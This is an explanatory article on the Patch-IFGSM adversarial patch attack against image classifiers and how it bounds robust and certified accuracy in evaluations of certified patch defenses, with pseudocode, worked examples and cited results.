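# Patch-IFGSM: the iterative gradient patch attack, and what it can show about certified defenses

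## Patch attacks and the four ways of measuring accuracy

Patch-IFGSM is a method for attacking image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. It picks a small square in the picture and adjusts the pixels inside it, step by step, until the classifier gives a wrong answer. IFGSM stands for Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method, an older method for making such steps. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, used the attack to break two published defenses. They then used it against their own defense, the first to come with a mathematical proof that, for certain images, no patch of a given size can change the classifier's answer. Such a proof for a single image is called a certificate. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, built a second certified defense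 and adapted the attack to it.

An attack can show that a classifier fails on an image, and a certificate can show that it cannot fail. Usually, some images have neither a successful attack nor a certificate, so we don't know whether the classifier can fail on them.

### Scores, loss and gradient

A picture reaches a classifier as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each image has 32×32 pixels with three color values apiece. That makes 3,072 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. From these the network computes one number per class, the logit, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into positive scores that add up to 1:

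$$s_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a three-class network produces logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship, the softmax scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. People often read these as probabilities, but the formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with a score of 0.67 are right two times in three.

The loss combines the scores into a single measure of how badly the network is doing on an image whose true class is known. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\ln s_y$, where $s_y$ is the score of the true class $y$. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 1.41 if it shows a dog. An attacker needs this number because it changes smoothly with the pixels, whereas the prediction stays right until it suddenly flips, so checking only whether it is right doesn't show how close the attack is to succeeding. The loss is still only a proxy for error, though. The prediction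 is certainly right while the loss is below 0.69, because the true class then scores above one half. With ten classes, it is certainly wrong once the loss passes 2.30. Between these values, the outcome depends on how the rest of the score is divided among the other classes.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is a list of slopes, one for each of the image's 3,072 color values. A positive slope means that raising that value slightly raises the loss. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights and lower the loss, whereas an attacker uses them to change the image and raise it. One forward and one backward pass through the network give all the slopes. They are accurate only for small changes, so the attacker takes a small step, recomputes the slopes and repeats. A few steps can be enough to fool an undefended network. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in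 Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of three steps per image against a standard network, with no color value changed by more than 4/255.

### From invisible noise to stickers

Doldo and colleagues worked with the older kind of attack, which may change every pixel, but only slightly. It suits an attacker who can edit the image file. Someone who wants to fool a camera can't shift the colors of a whole street scene by 4/255, but can put a sticker on something in it.

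Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, trained a single patch over many images, placing it at a random position, size and angle each time so that it would work in scenes not used in training. A network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker of the patch on the table, the same network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The survey by Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, credits this work as the first demonstration of a trained patch.

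A few weeks later, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) showed in *LaVAN* how small a patch could be if it was only applied digitally. Theirs was a 42×42 square in a 299×299 image, about 2% of the pixels, placed near a corner to avoid covering the main object. When a patch was tuned to one image and one position, shifting it by a single pixel restored the original prediction. They also trained patches to work on any image. These patches changed the prediction from the original class on all 100 test images when their pixel values could fall outside the valid range for an image, and in 78.9% of attempts when the values had to stay within it. Any claim about robustness to patches therefore has to specify which pixel values the attacker may use, as well as the size of the patch.

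Researchers still study patch attacks because they can be carried out in the physical world, recently including against robots. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, disrupt a robot's handling of a chosen object by placing a patch beneath it. It is less clear how much danger stickers pose to finished products. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of four commercial car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle. The attackers did not know the systems' inner workings. Work on certified defenses assumes an attacker who does, since a defense that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one with partial knowledge.

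### The threat model

Chiang and colleagues set out the attacker's powers precisely. The attacker knows the whole classifier: its weights, and also any step that cleans up the image before it reaches the network. (The field calls this a white-box attacker.) The attacker chooses a location $l$ from a set $L$ of allowed locations, and a patch $p$ from a set $P$. Unless stated otherwise, $P$ contains every $m \times m$ square of pixels with values in $[0,1]$. An operator $A(x, p, l)$ then pastes $p$ onto the image $x$ at $l$. Written out,

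$$A(x,p,l) = (1 - M_l)\odot x + M_l \odot p_l ,$$

where $M_l$ is a mask equal to 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, $p_l$ is the patch moved to location $l$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The patch replaces what was there, so a pixel inside the square may go from black to white. Pixels outside do not change at all. The attacker succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class.

The set $L$ has two versions. In the weaker one, the patch can sit only in a corner of the image, which Chiang and colleagues found was enough to break existing defenses on large photographs. In the stronger one, the patch can sit anywhere, even on top of the object, and they used this version to evaluate their certified defense.

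Together these choices determine the threat set, the collection of all images that the attacker can produce from $x$:

$$B(x) = \{A(x,p,l) : p \in P,\ l \in L\}$$

There are too many possible patches to check one at a time. A 5×5 patch covers about 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image and has 28×28 = 784 possible positions. At each position the attacker sets 75 color values. Even if each value were limited to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, there would be more than $10^{180}$ possible patches per position.

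The threat set also includes shapes other than squares. The attacker can leave some of the 25 pixels at their original values, which produces a bar, a diamond or an irregular blot. A certificate for 5×5 squares therefore also covers every shape that fits inside a 5×5 square. A line one pixel wide and six long is outside the threat set, even though it changes only six pixels, because no 5×5 square contains it.

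### Robust accuracy in one formula

The quantity a defender would most like to know is, in the notation of Chiang and colleagues,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X}\ \min_{p\in P,\ l\in L}\ \mathcal{X}\big[f(A(x,p,l);\theta)=y\big].$$

In this formula, the classifier $f$, with weights $\theta$, receives the patched image. The bracket $\mathcal{X}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the prediction is the true class $y$ and 0 otherwise. The minimum is taken over every patch and every location, so it equals 1 only if the classifier is right on the entire threat set. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this minimum over images drawn from a distribution $X$. For a finite test set, the result is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted patch.

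The minimum is inside the average, so the attacker can tailor a new patch to each image. The sticker of Brown and colleagues had to work on every image, so describing it would require choosing $p$ once, outside the average. An attacker who must use one patch for all images can never do better than one who can choose a new one for each image, so robustness to tailored patches implies robustness to universal ones. Levine and Feizi say their guarantee covers both kinds.

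In general, nobody can compute the formula exactly for a neural network. The network's output is not a convex function of the pixels, so gradient steps can stop at a patch that no small change makes more damaging, even when a far more damaging patch exists.

### Four accuracies and their order

Since the true figure is out of reach, evaluations surround it with figures that people can measure. All four are shares of a test set:

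- *Clean accuracy* is the share of unattacked images that the classifier gets right.
- *True robust accuracy* is the value of the formula above: the share it gets right on every member of the threat set.
- *Attacked accuracy* is the share it still gets right after one particular attack has done its work. Chiang and colleagues call this "empirical adversarial accuracy".
- *Certified accuracy* is the share it gets right and for which there is also a certificate covering the whole threat set.

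Both halves of the last definition matter, because a wrong prediction can be as stable as a right one, and a guarantee that it will not change is then of little use. Recent work on patches, including *CertMask* (2025) and *MRCert* (2026), still reports clean and certified accuracy as its main figures.

The order of the four follows from looking at one image at a time. For an image $x$, let $c$, $r$, $a$ and $v$ each be 1 or 0 according to whether $x$ counts towards clean, true robust, attacked and certified accuracy. Then

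$$v \le r \le a \qquad\text{and}\qquad r \le c .$$

If a valid certificate exists and the prediction is right, the classifier is right on all of $B(x)$, so $v = 1$ implies $r = 1$. The attack produces one member of $B(x)$, so a classifier that is right on all of $B(x)$ is right on that member, and $r = 1$ implies $a = 1$. The last inequality holds because the attacker can paste the original pixels back, which means the untouched image is also in $B(x)$, and a classifier that gets it wrong has $r = 0$. Averaging over the same images preserves each inequality, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and attacked accuracy and clean accuracy are both upper bounds.

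Ten imaginary images show how the figures come apart.

| Images | Clean | True robust | Attacked | Certified | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | right | right | yes | The proof succeeds |
| 5 | right | right | right | no | No bad patch exists, but the proof is too coarse to show it |
| 6–7 | right | wrong | right | no | A bad patch exists and the attack misses it |
| 8 | right | wrong | wrong | no | The attack finds a bad patch |
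| 9 | wrong | wrong | right | no | The patch happens to correct an error |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no | The classifier fails regardless |
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% | 80% | 40% | |

An evaluator can measure every column except the second. Images 5, 6 and 7 look identical to the evaluator, because none of them has a certificate and no attack on them succeeded.

Image 9 shows why the order contains no inequality between attacked and clean accuracy. This also happens in practice. Chiang and colleagues tested Digital Watermarking, a defense that blanks out a suspicious region of every image, on CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches. Clean accuracy was 45.3%, but accuracy was 59.3% under an attack that didn't take the defense into account, because the defense tended to remove the patch from attacked images and part of the object from clean ones. An evaluator can avoid this by counting an image as misclassified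 if the classifier fails on either the original or the attacked version. Both versions belong to the threat set, so the result is still an upper bound, and often a tighter one. In the imaginary example, it drops from 80% to 70%.

Another reason to include clean accuracy in every report is that a program can be perfectly robust without being accurate. No attack can change the output of a program that answers "cat" to everything, but on ten equally common classes its clean, attacked, true robust and certified accuracies are all 10%.

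Published results differ in how narrowly they bound true robust accuracy. For 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, the certified models of Chiang and colleagues averaged 33.9% clean, 29.1% attacked and 24.9% certified accuracy. True robust accuracy is therefore between about 25% and 29%, give or take a couple of points because the attacked figure comes from a sample of 400 images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers for 5×5 patches on 32×32 traffic signs, which are easier and more uniform images. Clean accuracy was 93.2%, attacked accuracy 80.9% and certified accuracy 53.5%, all on the same 2,000 images, which leaves a 27-point gap between the attacked and certified figures. The attack tried one random position per image and tuned the patch against the network without its defense, so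 an attack designed with the defense in mind might well lower the 80.9%.

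## The attack, step by step

The attack on the traffic-sign classifiers tried one random position per image. Patch-IFGSM tries many positions, one after another, and at each of them it searches for pixel values that raise the loss as far as possible. Levine and Feizi give the fullest account of the procedure. With $J$ for the loss and $A$ for the operator that pastes a patch onto an image, it runs as follows:

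```
input:  image x, true class y, patch size m,
        R restarts, T steps per restart, step size α

best_loss ← −∞
repeat R times:
    l  ← random location for an m × m square
    p  ← m × m pixels, every color value drawn uniformly from [0, 1]
    x' ← A(x, p, l)
    repeat T times:
        g  ← gradient of J(x', y), restricted to the square
        p  ← p + α · sign(g)
        p  ← clip p to [0, 1]
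        x' ← A(x, p, l)
        if J(x', y) > best_loss:
            best_loss  ← J(x', y)
            best_image ← x'
return best_image
```

Each pass through the outer loop is one random restart. It begins by choosing where the square goes and filling it with noise, which covers whatever the photograph showed there. The attack then computes the gradient and uses only the slopes inside the square. It raises each value with a positive slope by $\alpha$, lowers each value with a negative slope by $\alpha$, and sets anything that has left the valid range to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. All pixels outside the square keep their original values throughout. In one line, a step is

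$$p^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(p^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_p\, J(A(x,p^{t},l),\,y)\big)\Big).$$

The patch's location stays fixed during a restart, because the gradient shows how the loss changes with pixel values but doesn't show which way to move the patch. To try another location, the attack starts again with new noise.

The attack returns the image with the highest loss from any step of any restart. This rule has a small flaw, because the classifier may still be right about that image even when the search has found another that it gets wrong. For example, in a ten-class problem, one patch might give the true class a score of 0.30 and every other class about 0.08. The prediction is right and the loss is 1.20. Another patch might give the true class 0.40 and one other class 0.50, which makes the prediction wrong but the loss only 0.92. The attack returns the first image,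 and the evaluator records a failure even though the search had found a patch that worked. When Levine and Feizi attacked their own classifier, they avoided this problem by checking the prediction itself at every step.

### Why pixels may change without limit, and why only the sign counts

Whole-image attacks usually keep every pixel within a small distance $\epsilon$ of its original value, but the patch threat model allows patch pixels to take any value between 0 and 1. A tighter limit would leave part of the threat set unsearched and could make a classifier look more robust than it is, so Patch-IFGSM's clipping step enforces only the valid range. The original content of the square therefore has no influence on the search, and two photographs that differ only under the patch pose the same problem to an attacker working at that location.

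The reason for using the sign comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose that the loss is linear near the current image, with slopes $g_1, \dots, g_n$, and that the attacker may change each value by at most $\alpha$. Changes $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ then raise the loss by

$$\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i \;\le\; \alpha \sum_i |g_i| ,$$

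and the attacker reaches the right-hand side by choosing $\delta_i = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$ for every $i$. No other step within the limit does better. Goodfellow and colleagues applied this argument to the entire change they made to an image. In Patch-IFGSM it applies only to a single step, after which the attack computes new slopes.

The sum may also explain why a small patch can do so much damage. If the slopes are of similar size everywhere, the rise in loss depends on the total amount of change. A whole-image attack limited to 4/255 can change each of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image by that much, for a total of about 48. A 5×5 patch has only 75 color values, but each can change by as much as 1. If the useful direction is up as often as down, each value can move by one half on average, for a total of about 38. The two totals are close, even though the patch covers less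 than a fortieth of the image. This is only a rough guide, because the slopes change as a pixel goes from black to white.

Using the sign also keeps each step the same size when the gradient is tiny. With cross-entropy loss, the slope with respect to the true class's logit is $s_y - 1$. If the network is confident and gives the true class a score $s_y$ of 0.9999, that slope is −0.0001, and the slopes for the pixels are usually tiny too. A step proportional to the gradient would then hardly change the image.

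The drawback is that the step size doesn't depend on how much each pixel matters. A value with a slope of 0.04 moves as far as one with a slope of 11, and may overshoot its best setting. If a slope is exactly zero, its sign is also zero, so the value doesn't move. The attack therefore doesn't work against a classifier whose output changes only in jumps, unless the attacker finds another source of gradients.

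### Three steps on four pixels

A 2×2 patch in a grayscale image has four values, called A to D below. The gradients and losses are made up, and the step size is 0.05. Each gradient row gives the slopes for the image in the row above.

| | A | B | C | D | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Gradient | +3.0 | +0.2 | −11.0 | −0.04 | |
| After step 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
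| Gradient | +2.5 | +0.5 | −9.0 | +0.1 | |
| After step 2 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 1.43 |
| Gradient | +1.2 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −0.06 | |
| After step 3 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 1.39 |

The first step would raise B from 0.97 to 1.02, which is above the maximum pixel value, so the attack clips it to 1.00 (white). In the second step the gradient at B is still positive, so clipping keeps the pixel at 1.00. In the third step the gradient is negative, and the pixel drops to 0.95. It doesn't return to 0.97 because the 0.05 step starts from 1.00.

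C has by far the steepest slope and accounts for most of the rise in the loss over the first two steps, although it moves no further than A. D hardly affects the loss and alternates between 0.40 and 0.35.

The third step lowers the loss slightly, from 1.43 to 1.39, even though every pixel moved in the direction of its slope. The slopes were correct at the old image but not accurate over a step of 0.05. The attack therefore keeps the image from step 2, where the true class has a score of $e^{-1.43} \approx 0.24$. This is less than a third, so if the network has three classes, another class must have a higher score and the prediction is wrong. After step 1 the score was 0.35, which doesn't show whether the prediction was right.

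### The published settings

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi used 80 random starts, 150 steps per start and a step size of 0.05. At that step size, a pixel can go from black to white in 20 steps, and from a random starting value it needs about ten on average to reach either end. In 150 steps, it could cross the whole range seven and a half times. The attack therefore has enough steps to move every pixel to either end of the range, and can use most of them to respond to new gradients as the other pixels change.

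The step size limits how finely the attack can tune a patch. Within one restart, a pixel that has not reached a bound can only take values that differ from its starting value by multiples of 0.05. Once it has reached 0 or 1, it can only take the 21 values 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. If the best value lies between two of these, the pixel tends to jump back and forth between them, as D does in the example. The attack keeps the best image from any step, so a bad jump at the end doesn't affect the result, but it still can't reach the values in between.

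For comparison, Levine and Feizi also ran a whole-image IFGSM attack, with 50 steps of 0.5/255 and no random start. The patch attack's steps are about 25 times as large. A small step makes sense when a pixel may move only a few levels from its original value, but at 0.5/255 a patch pixel would need 510 steps to cross the full range.

The full patch attack takes 80 × 150 = 12,000 steps per image, each with a forward and a backward pass. For the 500 test images in Levine and Feizi's experiment, this is six million steps per classifier. The 80 starts cover only a fraction of the 784 possible positions of a 5×5 patch, so whether 80 is enough depends on how much the patch's position affects the attack's success.

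### From one step to many

The oldest ancestor of the attack is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It takes one step from the original image:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

Earlier attacks relied on slow numerical optimization. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted an attack fast enough to run during training, and FGSM needs only one gradient. For a linear classifier with two classes, the step is the most damaging change within the limit. On such a classifier, trained to tell handwritten threes from sevens, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with $\epsilon = 0.25$. For a deep network the linear argument is only approximate, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* offers no guarantee that the result is the worst case. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) also stresses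 that the method was designed for speed and doesn't try to find the best attack.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single large step with many small ones. After each step, they clipped every pixel to stay within $\epsilon$ of its original value and within the valid range. They called this the "basic iterative method", and later writers call it I-FGSM or IFGSM. On the scale from 0 to 255, each step changed a pixel by 1, and the number of steps was the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\,\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 16$, this gives 20 steps, four more than are needed to reach the limit. On a large photograph classifier, the iterative method fooled the network more often than FGSM when $\epsilon$ was below 48.

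The clipping rule in Patch-IFGSM is a special case of the one used by Kurakin and colleagues. If $\epsilon$ is as large as the whole pixel range, the $\epsilon$ limit never applies, and pixels are clipped only to the valid range. Adding a mask that freezes everything outside a square gives the inner loop of the patch attack. Kurakin and colleagues also pointed to a related attack by Sharif and others, which fooled face recognition by changing only the pixels on a pair of glasses. It could change those pixels a lot, while the attack by Kurakin and colleagues could make only small changes, though to every pixel.

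*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) placed the iterative method in a more general framework, projected gradient descent (PGD). Each round takes a gradient step and then projects the result, replacing it with the nearest allowed image. When the allowed set is a box, with a separate lower and upper limit for each value, projection means clipping each value to its limits. Mądry and colleagues also ran the search from many random starting points in the allowed set.

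By this description, Patch-IFGSM is PGD with random restarts, although it is named after the older method, IFGSM. For a fixed patch location, the allowed images form a box. For a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10, 75 color values can vary between 0 and 1, and every other value is fixed. The full threat set $B(x)$ consists of 784 such boxes, one for each location. Each restart stays in the box where it began, so the attack needs restarts to move between locations and to escape poor patches.

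### The name, and attacks that resemble it

Chiang and colleagues call their attack "IFGSM" and give no step size, number of steps or number of restarts. The instructions published with their code cover training and certification but give no attack settings either. The name "patch-IFGSM" and the account of the algorithm come from Levine and Feizi, who credit the attack to Chiang and colleagues. Levine and Feizi's code includes separate attack scripts for their certified classifier and for an undefended baseline.

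Levine and Feizi used 80 starts, 150 steps and a step size of 0.05 in their experiments. Neither paper shows that Chiang and colleagues used the same settings, although both groups worked at the University of Maryland, so Levine and Feizi may have known details that the earlier paper left out.

Patch-IFGSM is easy to confuse with PI-FGSM, the "Patch-wise Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method", which *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a few months later. PI-FGSM may change every pixel in the image, by at most 16 levels out of 255 in the paper's illustrations. "Patch-wise" refers to the clumped texture of the noise. The method multiplies the usual step size by an amplification factor, so many pixels reach the limit early. It then uses the excess that clipping would discard to change neighboring pixels.

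Gao and colleagues also had a different purpose. They wanted noise that transfers, meaning that an attacker can compute it on one network and use it to fool another whose weights are unknown. Patch-IFGSM computes its gradients on the classifier it attacks.

The mix-up could spoil an evaluation, because the software library torchattacks includes the method of Gao and colleagues under the name PIFGSM, with a default limit of 16/255. Its images generally differ from the original all over, so they lie outside the threat set of a patch certificate. Running it against a certified patch defense would therefore show nothing about whether the certificate holds. Something close to Patch-IFGSM may be available in current software under another name. *Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a tutorial for the library SecML-Torch, uses the term "PGD-patch" for a version of PGD that changes only a chosen region.

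Two attacks from the previous section place a visible patch on the image but search for it differently. Brown and colleagues' printable stickers are universal, whereas Patch-IFGSM optimizes a new patch for every image. A universal patch usually has to be larger. According to Karmon and colleagues, the stickers had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of the tested conditions, even when the attacker knew the network.

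The basic form of LaVAN, the attack of Karmon and colleagues, is more similar to Patch-IFGSM because it also tunes a patch to a single image. It starts from an all-zero patch at a fixed location near a corner, and each step is proportional to the gradient itself. It aims at a particular wrong class, raising that class's logit and lowering the logit of the class that currently ranks highest, instead of using cross-entropy. The search stops when the network gives the target class a score of at least 0.9, or after 10,000 steps.

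Making a classifier predict a chosen target class is harder than making it predict any wrong class. In the test where patch values could leave the valid range, Karmon and colleagues got the classifier to predict the target with at least 90% confidence in 79% of cases. The target became the top class in 91% of cases, and the prediction changed from the original class in 98%. Only this last kind of success matters for robust accuracy, so Patch-IFGSM has no target and just tries to lower the score of the true class.

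### Results on undefended classifiers

Chiang and colleagues first measured the attack's effect on networks with no defense. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of 28×28-pixel grayscale images of handwritten digits. The patch could go anywhere in the image.

| Dataset | Patch | Values the attacker sets | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2×2 | 4 | 98.4% | 80.1% |
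| MNIST | 5×5 | 25 | 98.5% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2×2 | 12 | 66.3% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5×5 | 75 | 66.5% | 0.4% |

The accuracies under attack come from 400 random images per dataset, and all figures are averages over three models. With 5×5 patches, the CIFAR-10 networks classified fewer than two of the 400 images correctly on average. These networks were weak classifiers even before the attack, since a deeper and wider network that Chiang and colleagues also trained reaches about 89% clean accuracy. The MNIST networks started at 98.5% accuracy, and a 5×5 patch, which covers 3.2% of the image, reduced that to 3.3%, or about 13 of the 400 images.

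The missing settings matter little for the 5×5 results. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, however the attacker found the patches. True robust accuracy on these samples is therefore at most 3.3% for MNIST and 0.4% for CIFAR-10, and a stronger attack could lower these figures only slightly.

The 2×2 results are harder to interpret. Four grayscale pixels may be too few to fool the MNIST networks on most digits, in which case 80.1% is close to their true accuracy under attack. Alternatively, many of the surviving images may have a damaging patch at a position that the search never tried, or tried from a poor starting point. Chiang and colleagues report no certified accuracy for the undefended networks, so no lower bound rules this out, and without the number of restarts a reader can't judge how thorough the search was.

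## Random restarts and the search over positions

Each restart of Patch-IFGSM draws a new position as well as new pixel values. The attack can therefore miss a damaging patch because it never tries the right position or because the pixel search there gets stuck.

Patch-IFGSM has to repeat its whole pixel search at every position it tries, because a patch tuned at one position rarely works at another. Karmon and colleagues found that shifting a tuned patch by one pixel could make it ineffective. *TAPDreamer* (2026) reports a similar result for patches against robot-control models. The robot completed none of its tasks when a patch was tuned separately for each of the four corners. When the upper-left patch was copied unchanged to the other three corners, the robot completed 93.5% to 95% of its tasks, about as many as with a random patch.

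### The odds of finding a vulnerable position

A 5×5 patch can occupy 784 positions on a CIFAR-10 image. Random draws sometimes repeat, so 80 of them cover 76 positions on average, just under a tenth of the total.

Call a position vulnerable if some choice of pixel values there makes the classifier wrong, and let $q$ be the share of vulnerable positions for a given image. Suppose for now that every try at a vulnerable position succeeds. One restart then misses with probability $1-q$, so the chance that at least one of $R$ restarts succeeds is

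$$1-(1-q)^R .$$

For a 95% chance, $R$ has to be at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-q)$.

| Vulnerable positions | $q$ | Chance of success with 80 restarts | Restarts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 9.7% | 2,348 |
| about 8 | 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 29 | 3.7% | 95% | 80 |
| about 78 | 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |

Drawing positions independently is wasteful when only a few are vulnerable. An evaluator who shuffles the 784 positions and tries each once will reach a lone vulnerable one within 784 restarts, a third of the 2,348 in the table. With only 80 restarts, shuffling hardly helps, raising the chance of reaching that position from 9.7% to 10.2%.

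In practice, a try at a vulnerable position can fail. Let $s_l$ be the chance that a run at position $l$ succeeds from random pixel values, with $s_l = 0$ wherever no damaging patch exists. The chance that a single restart succeeds is then the average over all positions,

$$p = \frac{1}{784}\sum_l s_l ,$$

and $p$ takes the place of $q$ in the formula. If 1% of positions are vulnerable and half the tries there work, $p$ is 0.5%. The chance of success with 80 restarts falls from 55% to 33%, and a 95% chance takes 598 restarts. Visiting every position once is no longer enough either. If there is one vulnerable position and half the tries there work, the evaluator needs five passes over the image, or 3,920 restarts, to have a 97% chance of finding a damaging patch.

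Random restarts are more likely to cover the positions that matter against Levine and Feizi's certified classifier, which uses column smoothing. A network classifies one narrow vertical band of the image at a time, and the class with the most votes wins. Moving a patch up or down leaves it in the same bands, so mainly its horizontal position matters, and there are only 28 horizontal positions. The chance that 80 restarts all miss a given one is $(27/28)^{80}$, or about 5%, so on average they leave one or two of the 28 untried. An evaluator could avoid this by trying each horizontal position three times, which takes 84 restarts. The 5% figure is somewhat optimistic because the vertical position still has some effect, as it determines which part of each band the patch covers.

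### How many positions are vulnerable

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) measured how much position matters for patches with fixed contents by pasting them onto ImageNet photographs at every second pixel in each direction. A 25×25 patch, covering about 1.25% of the image, fooled a standard network in 19% of cases when placed at random, but 79% of the images had at least one position where it worked. With a 50×50 version of the same patch, the figures were 39% and 84%. The random-placement figure is also the average share of positions where the patch works, so many images must have had far fewer working positions than average. A patch tuned to each image and position would probably work in more places.

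Defended classifiers are likely to have fewer vulnerable positions. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, mapped where patches succeeded over 1,000 restarts. Patches could succeed at nearly every allowed position against an ordinary network, but only at specific positions against networks trained on attacked images. Random restarts are therefore least reliable against defended classifiers, where robustness tests matter most.

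### More restarts or longer runs

An evaluator can also use the budget for longer runs at each position. Rao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 8×8 patches placed outside the central 10×10 pixels. Like Patch-IFGSM, their basic attack starts from random pixel values at a random position and takes signed gradient steps. The table shows accuracy under attack for a small budget and for two ways of using a budget ten times as large.

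| What the network saw in training | 3 restarts, 100 steps | 30 restarts, 100 steps | 3 restarts, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Patches of random noise | 6.2% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Attack patches at one fixed position | 56.7% | 28.8% | 26.1% |
| Attack patches at random positions | 81.9% | 67.0% | 42.8% |

Longer runs did far more damage than extra restarts to the network in the last row, but extra restarts worked slightly better against the one trained on random noise. An evaluator who doesn't know which case applies should try both. These step counts can't be compared directly with Levine and Feizi's 150, because the number of steps an attack needs depends on its step size.

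### The cost of trying every position

At 150 steps per position, one pass over all 784 positions takes 117,600 gradient steps per image, compared with 12,000 for 80 restarts. With column smoothing, each step requires running the network on 32 bands. Levine and Feizi measured about 0.006 GPU-seconds to classify a CIFAR-10 image this way. At that rate, the forward passes alone would take about 10 hours for 80 restarts on 500 images and about 100 hours for the exhaustive search. The backward passes add to both figures. The exhaustive search is slow but feasible for a final evaluation. It soon becomes impractical on larger images, since a 20×20 patch has 42,025 possible positions in a 224×224 image.

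Chiang and colleagues check every position when they certify an image, using one pass through the network for each. One pass is enough because it bounds the effect of all possible pixel values at once.

### Cheaper ways to choose a position

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, judged it too slow to run a gradient search at every position. Their rectangular occlusion attack slides a plain gray rectangle across the image, finds where it raises the loss most, and runs the gradient search only there. On 32×32 traffic sign images, they tried every second pixel in each direction, which takes at most 256 forward passes. A faster version computes one gradient of the loss on the original image and adds up the squared gradient values inside each candidate rectangle. It then tries the gray rectangle only at the 10 positions with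 the highest totals.

The gray rectangle shows where hiding part of the image does the most harm, but a tuned patch may do more harm somewhere else. The attack tunes the patch at only one position, so a bad choice can't be corrected. It is also unclear how much weaker the faster version is. Wu and colleagues trained networks on patches from each version and then attacked 40 stop signs with stickers. When training used 7×7 squares and 30 gradient steps, accuracy was 90.5% with the full scan and 84% with the faster version. With 10×5 rectangles and 50 steps, the faster version did better, at 81.5% against 73.5%.

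Gray probes are still in use. *InfraQR* (2026), an attack on models that interpret infrared images, tries a gray square at positions along the edge of the image and then fixes the position. One reason it gives is that optimizing position and content together would make comparisons between patch designs less controlled. Fixing the position makes sense for comparing attacks, but an evaluator testing a defense wants the most damaging patch, however the attack finds it.

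A short gradient search is probably a better probe than a gray square, because it tests what a tuned patch can do. *InfraPatch* (2026), another attack on infrared models, runs 10 steps at each of up to five random positions. If none succeeds, it continues from the best one for up to 290 more steps, for a maximum of 340 steps per image. The same idea would fit into Patch-IFGSM's budget of 12,000 steps. Ten steps at each of the 784 positions would take 7,840, leaving enough to continue the 29 most promising runs for another 140 steps each. This search could miss positions where the attack looks unpromising after 10 steps but would succeed after 100.

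Rao and colleagues let the patch move during the pixel search. After each gradient step, their attack tries shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right. It keeps the shift that raises the loss most, or leaves the patch in place if no shift raises it. This takes four extra forward passes per step. With 3 restarts of 50 steps, these moves lowered attacked accuracy from 83.2% to 74.3% on the network trained on randomly placed attack patches. In a much larger search with 33 restarts, they lowered it only from 39.1% to 36.7%, perhaps because the restarts had already found many of the weak positions.

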